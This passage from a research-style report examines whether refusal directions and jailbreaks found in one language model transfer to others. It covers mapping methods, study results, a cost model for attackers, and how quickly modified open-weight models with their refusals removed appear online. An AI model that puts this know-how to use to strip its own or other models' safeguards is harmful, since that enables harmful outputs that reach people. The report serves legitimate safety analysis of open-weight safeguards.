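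Researchers used vision-language models to compare text and image attacks on the same kind of system. Gupta and colleagues took 16 models from Prismatic, the suite that supplied most of the models in the earlier image study. They optimised text strings against two models at a time and tried them on the other 14. Success on the new models ranged from 0% to 100%, and seemed higher when they shared a language model with the source models. Sharing a vision component made little difference.

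The proposed explanation for the failed image attacks is that images behave more like internal attacks than like text. In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns the image into a set of features, and a projector converts those features into vectors that the language model can process. Each model has its own projector, so the same disturbance in an image can reach two language models as completely different vectors.

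Measurements on 100 images fit this account. Immediately after the projector, no two models represented the images similarly, but by the final layer, models built on the same language model did. Gupta and colleagues also optimised perturbations directly on the projector's output, bypassing the projector. These perturbations transferred, even though they were internal attacks. The account does not cover Chameleon, which has no such projector. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the two Chameleon models also represent images differently, but they did not test this.

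### When internal attacks did transfer

The clearest transfer of an internal attack between language models was between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saved a copy every 200 steps, up to 800, which gave them 13 models including the original. Soft prompts made for one of these models consistently worked on others, often as well as on the source model, even when the two had been fine-tuned on different data.

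To measure how closely two models' representations matched, the team ran both on the same 100 texts and compared the activations. One measure, the average cosine similarity between the two models' activations for the same text, was above 0.9 for every pair of fine-tuned models and below 0.05 for every pair of independently developed ones.

The other measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among the texts. Let $A$ and $B$ hold the two models' activations, with one row per text. Then $K = AA^\top$ and $L = BB^\top$ list how similar each text is to every other text within each model, and

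$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(KK)\,\mathrm{Tr}(LL)}}.$$

Rotating a model's activations replaces $A$ with $AQ$, which leaves CKA unchanged because $AQQ^\top A^\top = AA^\top$. Two models could therefore score almost perfectly on CKA and still have nearly perpendicular activations. The fine-tuned models all scored above 0.99, but independent pairs ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99. The cosine is more useful for someone hoping to copy a direction unchanged, because it depends on whether the coordinates match.

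The highest CKA (centred kernel alignment) scores may be misleading because the formula in the paper omits the centring step. Without it, activations with a large component common to all texts can score close to 1 regardless of other differences between the models.

Gupta and colleagues originally presented alignment as one sufficient condition for internal transfer, possibly among others. A revised version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, calls it "the deciding mechanism". It adds tests on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, and reports that aligning two models' representations restores transfer. Fine-tuned copies are imperfect evidence for the stronger claim because they share nearly all their weights as well as their geometry, so it is hard to tell how much of the transfer is due to alignment alone.

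### Real models are not random rotations of each other

As in the two-network example, a real transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) can have an exact counterpart whose internal activations are rotated. *QuaRot* (2024) sketches a proof that rotating the activations passed between a transformer's blocks, and adjusting the weights to match, leaves the output unchanged. This works because a common normalisation step, RMSNorm, divides the activations by their overall length, which a rotation does not change. *ARO* (2026) points out that the same rotation has to apply to the input embeddings, every layer and the output stage. An older normalisation step, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average activation, so the same rotation no longer preserves the output. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to convert models that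 use LayerNorm into an equivalent form that allows rotation.

A developer could therefore release a rotated copy of a model that behaved identically but resisted directions copied from the original. This would be poor protection, because an attacker could repeat the original attack on the rotated copy and find its refusal direction with the same amount of work as before.

Separately trained models differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. They compute different functions, and there may be no invertible matrix that relates their activations. Training also doesn't pick an orientation uniformly at random. The measured cosines below 0.05 are consistent with the random-orientation model, but they don't confirm its prediction that strong transfer is extremely unlikely. The figure of 3 in a billion applies to an idealised case and isn't the probability of transfer between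 real models such as Llama and Qwen.

The contrast between text and internal attacks is also less sharp in real models than in the two-network example, where text attacks transfer perfectly because the networks agree on every input. Real models disagree on some inputs, and how well text attacks transfer between them depends partly on how similarly they represent text. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 20 open-weight models on 10,329 jailbreak prompts and measured similarity by checking whether two models placed the same harmless prompts close together. Across 380 source-target pairs, the more similar the models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

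They then trained source models to imitate a target's replies to harmless requests. This made the models' representations more similar and improved transfer to the target, so the relationship is not just a correlation. The later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), adds that jailbreaks asking the model to play a persona transferred far more often than ones written in cipher.

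This does not contradict the rotation argument, because the similarity measure ignores rotation. Two models can group prompts the same way while using different coordinates. The shared grouping seems to be enough to help a text attack transfer, but a copied vector also needs the coordinates to match.

### Models from the same lineage

New open-weight models often descend from earlier ones, and related models share far more than the random-rotation model predicts. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes statistical tests that compare two models' weights and activations to determine whether they came from separate random starting points. The tests identified every related pair among 210 pairs of open-weight models, and they still worked when one model had been fine-tuned extensively.

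An attack does not necessarily transfer between models that are detectably related. Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether image attacks transferred between vision-language models that had started out identical and trained on overlapping data. An image that scored about 87.5% for harmful helpfulness on the model it was optimised against raised the other models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Further training also weakened transfer. After two more passes through the same data, the image raised the score of the further-trained version of the attacked model only from roughly 30% to about 40%. An image optimised against eight very similar models came close to the maximum score on most targets, but failed on one that had started out identical and trained in two stages instead of one. Schaeffer and colleagues had no precise definition of "highly similar", and this failure shows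 that similarity can be hard to judge from a model's history.

The refusal direction also moves during training. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked it while fine-tuning Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models on ordinary reasoning and conversation data. It drifted in all three, fastest early in training, and the drift was consistently strong in the deeper layers.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) trained three versions of each of three base models to refuse, one by imitating suitable replies, one by imitating replies that included safety reasoning, and one by learning to prefer good replies to bad ones. Their refusal directions differed from the base model's and from each other. The directions from plain imitation and preference training were the closest. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between these two fell from 0.8 in the middle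 layers to 0.72 in the late ones.

A cosine of 0.72 is far higher than a random rotation would produce in thousands of dimensions. Adding the sibling's direction would have about 72% of the effect of adding the model's own. Removing it would leave about 48% of a signal along the model's own direction, by the same geometry as before. Neither study tried one model's direction in another, so it is unknown whether a model with half its refusal signal would still refuse.

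## When representations can be matched across models

A refusal direction copied from one model fails in another because the two models use different coordinates. A learned mapping can convert between them, and researchers have used such mappings to transfer refusal and related signals between models of different sizes, families and architectures. The results range from near-total success to almost none, and depend heavily on which texts the researchers used to fit the mapping, because some texts also reveal the target model's own refusal direction.

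### Why separately trained models might resemble each other

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data for different purposes. Images and text both record parts of the same world, so a network that models enough of either will come to represent that world. Larger models with more varied training should therefore be more alike. Two language models can also be alike simply because they learned from overlapping text.

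Researchers disagree about how far this convergence goes. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for it overwhelming but finds no consensus on what models are converging towards. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues for a weaker version, in which models come to agree only on local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs lie closest to each other. The reason, according to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), is that once the measures are calibrated, agreement about neighbours still grows with model size, but the growth in CKA, the similarity score from the previous section, largely disappears.

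*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives another reason to distrust high similarity scores. Its models with random weights had a higher average CKA (0.864) than its trained models (0.612). Untrained models can't have converged on a model of reality, so a good part of the measured similarity must come from shared architecture. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also found that convergence depended on architecture, though it tested only four models.

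An attacker who can convert the relevant directions from one model to another does not need the two to share a model of reality. The *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) makes the narrower claim that models trained on the same or similar data have linearly related representations. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Chen, Merullo and colleagues found support for this claim by using simple linear mappings to transfer features between small and large language models. Two spaces can have the same neighbourhoods and still differ by a distortion that no linear mapping undoes, so matching neighbourhoods alone would not guarantee a linear relationship.

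### How a mapping can give away the answer

To fit a linear mapping, run both models on the same texts and record their activations as the rows of two matrices, $A$ for the source and $B$ for the target. Then find the matrix $T$ that minimises

$$\lVert AT-B\rVert^2.$$

$T$ need not be square, so the models can have different widths. The source's refusal direction $r_A$, written as a row, becomes $r_A T$ in the target. Some studies add a constant offset to the mapping, but the offset cancels when one average is subtracted from another. Between real models, $T$ is only approximate.

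An attacker who wants to remove the refusal direction needs a close approximation of it. By the geometry described earlier, removing a mapped direction with a cosine of 0.9 to the target's own would leave 19% of the refusal signal, and a cosine of 0.79 would leave 38%. Adding a direction tolerates more error, so experiments that add a mapped direction are an easier test of the mapping.

There is a more serious problem when the texts used for fitting include the harmful and harmless requests that define the refusal direction. Because that direction is a difference between averages, it is a weighted sum of rows:

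$$r_A=v^\top A,\qquad r_B=v^\top B,$$

where $v$ holds positive weights for the harmful requests and negative weights for the harmless ones. If there are fewer texts than activations per token, which for many models means fewer than about 4,000, least squares can usually fit them exactly, so that $AT=B$. Then

$$r_A T=v^\top AT=v^\top B=r_B.$$

The mapped direction is the target's own direction, and would be even if the two models had nothing in common, because the mapping has memorised the target's activations. A larger corpus or a constraint on $T$ makes the match inexact, but the mapping can still contain information about the target's direction. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* warns more generally that a flexible mapping can synthesise the target's refusal direction. Anyone who has run the target on those requests could get the direction by subtracting the averages, so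 such an experiment is closer to repeating the attack than to translating it.

That study addressed this by using a mapping that could only rotate the source's space. It trained a detector of harmful requests on a transformer and rotated it into Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, which passes information along a text without the attention mechanism that transformers use. On a category of requests left out of training, the rotated detector scored 0.75, compared with 0.78 for Falcon-Mamba's own detector and 0.5 for chance. Fitting the rotation on mismatched pairs of texts lowered the score on an easier test from 1.00 to 0.33. These results are good evidence of shared structure. In all six transfers the study compared, removing mapped refusal directions raised attack success about as much as removing the target's own. However, the texts used to fit those mappings included harmful requests, so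 this result is weaker evidence that an attacker could do without such requests.

### Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted linear mappings in both directions between each pair of the chat models Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B. Four of the six transfers were between model families, and the other two were between generations of Llama. They used the mappings to transfer directions for eleven concepts, including refusal and harmfulness, and added these directions to the target model's activations.

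They also tried copying the refusal direction without a mapping, which was possible between the two Llama models because they have the same width. On two-choice questions, Llama 2 gave the refusing answer a probability of 74%. Its own refusal direction raised this to 89%, and a mapped direction from Llama 3.1 raised it to 88%. Copying the Llama 3.1 direction unchanged lowered it to 45%. In Llama 3.1, the direction copied from Llama 2 lowered the probability from 77% to 49%. Both results directly support the rotation argument, and because they are close to chance, the copied directions seem to have disrupted the models' answers rather than steered them.

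The refusal directions had little effect on the models' open-ended replies. On a scale from 0 to 10, Llama 2's replies scored 2.1 for refusal with no intervention, 2.1 with its own direction and 2.3 with either mapped direction. The mappings don't explain the weak effect, since Llama 2's own direction did no better.

The harmfulness direction had much larger effects. The table gives the share of replies that a classifier judged harmful.

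| Source → target | No intervention | Target's own direction | Mapping fitted on harmfulness texts | Mapping fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Llama 2 | 0% | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 → Llama 2 | 0% | 96% | 96% | 36% |
| Llama 2 → Qwen2 | 0% | 88% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 → Qwen2 | 0% | 88% | 88% | 32% |
| Llama 2 → Llama 3.1 | 4% | 100% | 96% | 38% |
| Qwen2 → Llama 3.1 | 4% | 100% | 98% | 64% |

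The last column is a better test than the fourth, which Huang and colleagues emphasise. The results in the fourth column nearly match those of the target's own direction, but the algebra above predicts this for a mapping fitted on the texts that define the concept, whether or not the models share anything. In the last column, the mapping had to generalise from texts about a different concept, and harmful replies still rose by between 32 and 94 percentage points. The models do seem to share structure that a linear mapping can use, but for most pairs the mapped direction was far less effective than the target's own. Having the same developer did not help either, as Qwen2's direction worked much better in Llama 2 than Llama 3.1's did.

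The same caution applies to the study's transfer from a small model to a larger one. A direction from Qwen2 0.5B made Qwen2 7B produce harmful replies 88% of the time, although the small model never exceeded 54% under its own direction. The larger model also reached 88% with its own direction. The team fitted this mapping, too, on texts about harmfulness, so the 88% transfer result may mostly reflect how easy the 7B model was to steer.

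### Between sizes of one family

In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) learned mappings between models' activation spaces and used them to transfer steering vectors for two safety tasks: disabling backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training) and refusing harmful prompts. Several later studies build on this work. In experiments across the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the vectors changed the receiving models' outputs predictably. The researchers' main practical claim is that work on a smaller model can help to align a larger one, not that a direction from one family will work in another.

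Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested transfer between models of different sizes in the same family, using mappings fitted only on harmless requests. They took a direction associated with unsafe tool calls from a smaller model, mapped it into a larger one, and compared it with a direction computed in the larger model itself. They measured each direction's effect as the percentage-point increase in the rate of unsafe calls.

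| Source → target | Mapped direction | Target's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B → 27B | 76.0 | 0.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B → 14B | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 27.5 | 76.8 |

The mapped direction was far better in Qwen and far worse in Llama. The Qwen result suggests that a direction from another model can sometimes succeed where the usual method finds nothing useful. The usual method may have failed because the larger Qwen had produced very few unsafe calls from which to choose a layer. Random directions changed the rate of unsafe calls by at most 1.6 points. In the larger Llama, however, a direction computed from shuffled labels, which should carry no information about safety, raised the rate by 46.5 points, more than the mapped direction did. The Llama result is therefore poor evidence that the mapping carried a specific safety signal.

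### Between families, with ordinary text

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test, in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. They learned mappings for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using about a thousand ordinary conversations and no refusal data. They then used each model's refusal direction to suppress refusal in the others. (Their paper uses "source" and "target" the other way round.) The table shows the share of 387 harmful requests that three Llama models answered unsafely, according to a classifier.

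| Direction from | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other two Llama models | 88–90% | 81% | 69–76% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 34% | 40% | 8% |
| Qwen 3B | 49% | 37% | 9% |
| Qwen 7B | 91% | 84% | 80% |
| Gemma 2B | 87% | 78% | 32% |

Refusal directions can evidently transfer between model families. The direction from Qwen 7B worked at least as well in the Llama models as directions from other Llama models did. Being in the same family did not guarantee successful transfer. In Qwen 3B, the direction from Qwen 1.5B produced unsafe answers to only 6% of requests, while the one from Qwen 7B did so for 48%. Gemma's activations were the hardest to match with those of other models, yet its direction worked well in the two smaller Llama models. How accurately a mapping reproduces activations therefore does not reliably predict whether it will transfer an attack.

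The low figures don't prove that two models lack a shared refusal signal. Qwen 1.5B's direction achieved 8% in Llama 8B with the team's own mapping and 97% with a simpler one they included for comparison. An attacker would have had to try both on the new model to find out which worked.

The team also chose how strongly to apply each direction by testing it on harmful requests in the receiving model, so the whole procedure needed refusal data even though the mapping did not. Some tuning is hard to avoid when adding a direction, because its natural size differs so much between models. Gupta and colleagues found that it varied more than a thousandfold in their study of tool-using models.

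*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) describes each direction by how closely it aligns with the activations for 300 reference prompts. This gives all models a common set of coordinates, so there is no need to fit a separate mapping for each pair of models. Across ten behaviours, directions from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi had an average cosine of 0.79 with one another, but only 0.19 with Gemma's. These numbers are probably inflated, because Kim and Han picked the layer in each model that made the families look most alike.

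They then combined the refusal directions from four families and converted the result for use in Mistral, without computing a refusal direction there. Mistral's refusal rate was 22 to 46 percentage points higher, depending on the test, under the strongest push towards refusal than under the strongest push against it. The combined direction sometimes produced more refusals than Mistral's own. This shows that directions from several models can be combined into one that works in a new model, but it is only indirect evidence about removing refusal.

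### Eight pairs with near-total suppression

Cristofano (2026), in *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, reports the most consistent success. Across eight pairs of models, six of them cross-family, suppression derived from the source model cut the target's refusal rate to between 0% and 14%. The rate fell from 98% to 2% when the source was a small Qwen model and the target a larger Ministral one, and from 95% to 14% with a different Qwen and a smaller Ministral. Scores on mathematics and coding fell by at most 1.2 percentage points. In one cross-family pair, suppressing a random direction lowered refusal by only about 2 points.

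These results deserve less weight than their size suggests. They come from a single author who relied on one automated judge. Six of the eight pairs involve only Qwen and Ministral models. The paper labels another target "GPT-OSS-20B", but according to a note, it is an anonymised internal research model, so the result should not count as evidence about OpenAI's model of that name.

Cristofano also reports no comparison with a direction computed in the target itself, so it is impossible to tell whether the source contributed anything that the target could not have supplied. The reference texts that the target processes include harmful requests and stock refusals, although Cristofano says that the method uses no harmful requests or refusal data from the target. These texts are close to what an attacker would need to find the target's refusal direction in the usual way. The near-zero refusal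 rates are therefore clearer evidence that suppression worked in these targets than that it came from another model. Sudakov and colleagues kept refusal data out of their mappings, so their much less consistent results are probably a better guide to what a mapping alone can do.

### Fine-tunes and successors

An attacker may not need a mapping when the target descends directly from a model they have already studied. A fine-tune starts with its parent's weights and so inherits its coordinates, which is why the soft prompts in the previous section transferred so well between fine-tuned copies of one Llama model. A shared family name is weaker evidence of descent, because models of different sizes may have the same developer and much of the same training data but have started from separate random weights. The Llama models in Sudakov and colleagues' study are an exception, since Meta made the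 1B and 3B versions by pruning the 8B model and training the smaller networks to imitate larger ones. This may partly explain why directions transferred so easily between them and not between the Qwen models.

Fine-tuning can also change the relevant signal without changing the coordinates. Oozeer and colleagues learned mappings between base models and their fine-tuned versions that could switch a model between base and fine-tuned behaviour. They call these "lightweight safety switches". Such a switch could restore a safeguard or turn one off.

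*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how much of a parent model's geometry survives fine-tuning by applying detectors of harmful requests from eight models, unchanged and without any mapping, to fine-tuned versions of those models. The detectors still separated harmful from harmless requests in every fine-tune when applied at the request itself. They lost part of this separation at the end of the template text that follows the request, where earlier work found the signal for refusal, in the fine-tunes that had become less likely to refuse. Within each of the eight models, every fine-tune that weakened refusal kept less of the signal at that position than every fine-tune that did not.

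This test measured how well a signal could be read. Removing the parent model's refusal direction might work less well. But if that direction changes in the same way, it will fit best in the fine-tunes that still refuse, which are the only ones where an attacker has much use for it.

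## What transfer saves the attacker

A refusal direction mapped from another model sometimes works in a new one, so an attacker could in principle skip finding the new model's own. This usually saves little work, because finding the direction is one of the easiest steps in removing a model's safeguards. The attacker still has to get the model running, try different versions of the edit, and check that the result is compliant and competent. Transfer could save much more work if a developer had made the direction hard to find. In either case, it mainly helps the first person who modifies a model, since everyone else can download the result.

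### The cost of the first modified copy

Let $C$ be the cost of producing the first working modified copy of a new model:

$$C=\frac{D}{n}+E+S+V+H+L$$

- $D$ is the cost of developing the method, including the software and the early mistakes. An attacker who modifies $n$ models spreads it over all of them.
- $E$ is the cost of estimating the new model's refusal direction.
- $S$ is the cost of the search for the best candidate direction and the best way to apply it.
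- $V$ is the cost of checking the result, which means grading replies to harmful requests and testing the model's general abilities.
- $H$ is the cost of getting the model to run at all, including storage, processors and set-up time.
- $L$ is the value of any ability that the edit destroys. Nobody pays this as a bill, but it can stand for what the attacker would pay to get the ability back.

Transfer replaces $E$ and perhaps a share $s$ of the search. It also has a cost of its own, $M$, for relating the two models' activations. The saving is therefore

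$$E+sS-M,$$

which can never exceed $E+S$. Transfer does not reduce $H$, because the attacker has to run the new model to fit a mapping. It may increase $V$, since a borrowed direction is less reliable than the model's own and needs more checking.

Take an illustrative case in which $C$ is 1 and estimation accounts for 0.10 of it. If transfer replaced only the estimate, cost nothing and always worked, the total would fall to 0.90, a saving of 10%. If relating the two models cost 0.04, the saving would be 6%. If transfer also failed half the time, and the attacker then estimated the direction in the usual way, the expected saving would be

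$$0.5\times0.10-0.04=0.01,$$

or 1%. A failure rate of one half is not especially pessimistic. When Sudakov and colleagues transferred directions from Qwen and Gemma models into Llama models, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 8% to 91%.

Transfer would help more if it also saved part of the search. Suppose the search accounts for another 30% of the cost and a free, reliable transfer removes half of it. The total saving is then 25%, and it could not exceed 40% even if transfer removed the whole search.

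### Estimating a direction and searching for an edit

The 10% share is an assumption, but published experiments suggest the true share is lower. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) estimated refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The model only had to process each prompt, which takes much less computation than generating a reply.

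Cristofano's transfer method needed more data from the target. He described refusal as a mixture of 20 concepts and ran 50 prompts for each concept through the target model, 1,000 in all, plus a matched set of neutral prompts. That is about four times as many prompts as Kuo and colleagues used to estimate a direction from scratch, the step that the transfer replaced. Both numbers are small, and 1,000 short prompts take little compute to process.

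The search affects the result much more. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 configurations of the edit on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model hardened with SEAM, a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model answered in three test sets. When the team tried several configurations, a request counted as answered if any of them produced a harmful reply.

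| Test set | No edit | One random configuration | 20 random | Best one in a trial run | Best ten in a trial run | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2 | 4 | 39 | 58 | 70 | 73 |
| AdvBench | 0 | 4 | 49 | 84 | 96 | 96 |
| HarmBench | 1 | 5 | 56 | 8 | 93 | 93 |

Direction removal barely worked with a randomly chosen configuration. Trying many configurations, or testing them first and keeping the best, made it an effective attack. But the single best configuration from the trial run scored only 8% on HarmBench, so an attacker who settles on one edit too early may end up with a model that still refuses almost everything.

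The last column overstates what one modified copy can do. An attacker with 96 modified copies on a private machine could send each request to all of them, but someone who downloads a published copy has only that one.

By a rough calculation, estimation accounts for about 1% of the tokens, and trying configurations accounts for the rest. If each of the 256 prompts is 50 tokens long, estimation takes 12,800 tokens. Trying 96 configurations on 100 requests, with replies of 128 tokens, takes about 1.2 million. An attacker who tried only ten configurations would generate 128,000 tokens, which would raise estimation's share to 9%. The prompt length, number of requests and reply length are illustrative. The calculation also leaves out grading and the extra time that generating tokens takes compared with processing them, and including these would make estimation's share smaller.

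### What a working transfer could save

Avoiding the search therefore helps the attacker more than avoiding the estimate. Cristofano's method would avoid most of the search if it worked as reported. He used the concept prompts to match layers between the two models, fixed the strength of the edit in advance, and made the remaining choice by checking for damage on ordinary text. Sudakov and colleagues have stronger evidence, but their transfers replaced the estimate and only part of the search, because they still had to tune the strength of each direction on harmful requests in the receiving model.

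Transfer would most plausibly save an attacker money by letting them search for an edit on a smaller, related model. Each trial on a very large model occupies a rack of expensive processors, while the same trial on the smaller model might need only one. The attacker could then map a good edit into the large model, but couldn't count on it working, because Bonás and colleagues had mixed results with this kind of transfer.

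Transfer may also reduce the need for harmful requests, because an attacker can fit a mapping on ordinary text. This helps little when such requests are easy to get, and Kuo and colleagues took theirs from public collections. An attacker also needs some harmful requests to check whether the edit has worked.

Transfer might also save time. The attacker can study the source model and write the software before the new model comes out, but can't fit the mapping until the weights are public. By then, the attacker could instead make an estimate on the new model itself, which takes 256 prompts.

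### When a defence hides the direction

Transfer saves the attacker more if estimation becomes expensive. Suppose a defence multiplies the cost of estimation by 100 in the illustrative case above, from 0.10 to 10, and leaves the other costs unchanged. The total rises from 1 to 10.9. A free transfer that still worked would reduce the total to 0.9, saving 92%.

More generally, if estimation starts as a share $e$ of the total and a defence multiplies its cost by $k$, transfer can save at most

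$$\frac{ke}{1-e+ke}$$

of the new total by replacing the estimate. With $e=0.10$, this gives:

| Estimation becomes | Total cost | Cost with free transfer | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| no dearer | 1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 10 times dearer | 1.9 | 0.9 | 53% |
| 100 times dearer | 10.9 | 0.9 | 92% |
| 1,000 times dearer | 100.9 | 0.9 | 99% |

The third column is the worrying one for a developer, because an attacker with a working transfer avoids all the work that the defence adds to estimation.

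Whether a transferred direction would still work depends on the defence. If the defence hides the model's refusal direction, so that refusal still depends on it but the difference between the averages no longer reveals it, a direction from another model could succeed where the usual method fails. But if the defence spreads refusal over many directions, or trains the model to keep refusing when one is missing, a transferred direction should fail, as should the model's own.

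Transfer saves the attacker less if another attack is also cheap. If fine-tuning the defended model cost 2, an attacker would do that rather than spend 10.9 to remove its refusal direction without transfer. Transfer would then save 1.1 out of 2, or 55%, instead of 92%. A transferred direction becomes really valuable only once the defence has raised the cost of every cheap alternative.

Kuo and colleagues did not test this case. Their two defences aim to resist fine-tuning, and the team estimated a direction in the hardened models from the same 256 prompts as in the ordinary one. A more informative experiment would take the direction from a model before hardening, remove it from the hardened version, where it is hard to find, and see whether the refusals stop. The Qwen result from Bonás and colleagues is similar, in that a mapped direction worked far better than the larger model's own. But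 the larger model had not been hardened, and the experiment measured unsafe tool calls, so the result is only weak evidence that an imported direction can work better than a poor local estimate.

### Prices from 2023 to 2026

Removing safeguards was already cheap in 2023. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, describes an experiment from that year in which researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter open model on a single graphics card for less than $200 and cut its refusal rate to about 1%. In another 2023 experiment, researchers stripped the safety training from a commercial model by fine-tuning it on ten examples for a few dollars, with access only through its developer's service.

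By 2026, a beginner could perform direction removal on a small model. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story produced by the US radio network NPR, reports that free software automates the search and that a run can take as little as a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the job had once needed a senior data scientist and now needed only internet access and a laptop costing about $400. That can only be true of models that fit on such a laptop.

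The most detailed recent figures concern GLM-5.3, a much larger model. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports a study in which Fasano and colleagues removed the model's refusals using about 2,200 hours of processor time, which cost roughly $4,400. Refusals of clearly harmful requests fell from more than 90% to between 2% and 12%, with no loss on science questions. The team estimated that people who had done this before would need closer to 600 hours, or about $1,200.

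Experience therefore saves an estimated 1,600 of the 2,200 hours, or 73%. This saving belongs to $D$ in the cost model, the cost of learning the method, and the experienced team would still repeat the attack on each new model without importing a direction from an old one. If estimating the direction made up a tenth of the remaining $1,200, a perfect transfer would save $120, compared with the $3,200 saved by experience. The true saving from transfer is probably lower, because running a few hundred prompts should take minutes even on a model of this size. Most of the processor time must have gone on something else, presumably the search, the checks and the failed attempts.

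The 600-hour figure is an estimate from a competitor of GLM's developer. But the team's measured cost of $4,400 would support the same conclusion, since that is also a small sum for a company or criminal group.

Running the model can be a bigger obstacle than modifying it. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB of memory (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), which would take three 80 GB graphics processors and leave little room to spare. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1,400 GB and need 18 such processors. Hadley calls this a logistics barrier, one that disappears once somebody with enough hardware hosts a modified version for others.

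People have tried to remove safeguards from even very large models. Hadley cites a demonstration of targeted refusal removal on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. He also wrote that nobody outside Moonshot could say how Kimi K3 would behave once someone tried to remove its safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that, by November, sellers and hobbyists were advertising "unrestricted" or modified versions of the later Kimi K3.1, DeepSeek-4.1 and GLM-5.3. These advertisements are poor evidence of quality, but the maker of one modified GLM-5.3 reported that it refused 7.5% of harmful requests, which is at least within the range that Fasano and colleagues measured for their own version.

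Loss of ability is harder to estimate. Fasano and colleagues found no loss on science questions, but Hadley warns that stripped models can perform measurably worse and behave quite differently from the originals. A careless edit may take little processor time but still result in a large $L$.

Transfer saves the attacker nothing on tasks the model doesn't refuse in the first place. GLM-5.2, for example, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This fits CAISI's finding on exploit development.

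### How soon modified copies appear

GLM-5.3 also shows unusually clearly how soon a modified copy can follow a release. Z.ai, as Zhipu is known outside China, announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until Friday 28 August. Cornelißen reports that the company had found the model better at spotting software vulnerabilities than planned, and wanted to strengthen its safeguards first. Three days after the weights came out, a start-up launched a commercial version with the refusals removed, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026).

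Two weeks of hardening thus protected the model for at most three days. Others may have modified it sooner, and the three days include the time the company took to turn its version into a product. Vonk says that modified copies were online within days, and Hadley says the same of large open models in general. Transfer could shorten this delay by a day or two at most, and probably much less, since the attacker would still have to download the model and check the edited version.

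These examples come from models that many people wanted to modify. The first modified copy of a little-known model might take much longer to appear, or never appear, because nobody is interested in making one.

### Everyone after the first

Once somebody has published a working copy, other people don't need to estimate a direction or search for an edit. They pay only to download the model and run it. If $N$ people use the same copy, the average cost per person is

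$$\frac{C}{N}+d+r,$$

where $d$ is the cost of downloading the model and $r$ the cost of running it. Suppose the first copy costs $1,200 to make and transfer saves $120 of that. Shared among 1,000 users, the saving comes to 12 cents each.

Running costs would far exceed this saving. AISI notes that the only cost of running an open-weight model is computing power, but a serious task can use a lot of it. Vonk describes a session in which the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash worked for eight hours to build an exploit for a known browser flaw. At the developer's hosted prices, that session would have cost $20.40, or 170 times the 12 cents.

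In May 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, listed more than 6,000 models with their refusals removed by direction removal, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU. They outnumbered models whose safeguards people had removed in other ways. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 in July, but his count covers several labels, including "uncensored", so the difference may not reflect growth. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 repositories on the site to track how people modify and redistribute such models, but that is its sample size and isn't comparable with the other counts.

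All these figures count listings, many of which may be near-duplicates, such as the same edited model compressed to different sizes. A label also doesn't guarantee that the edit works. Still, the tenfold rise since 2024 is far too large to dismiss. The site removed one modified GLM-5.3 in October, but Stokel-Walker found others still there in November.

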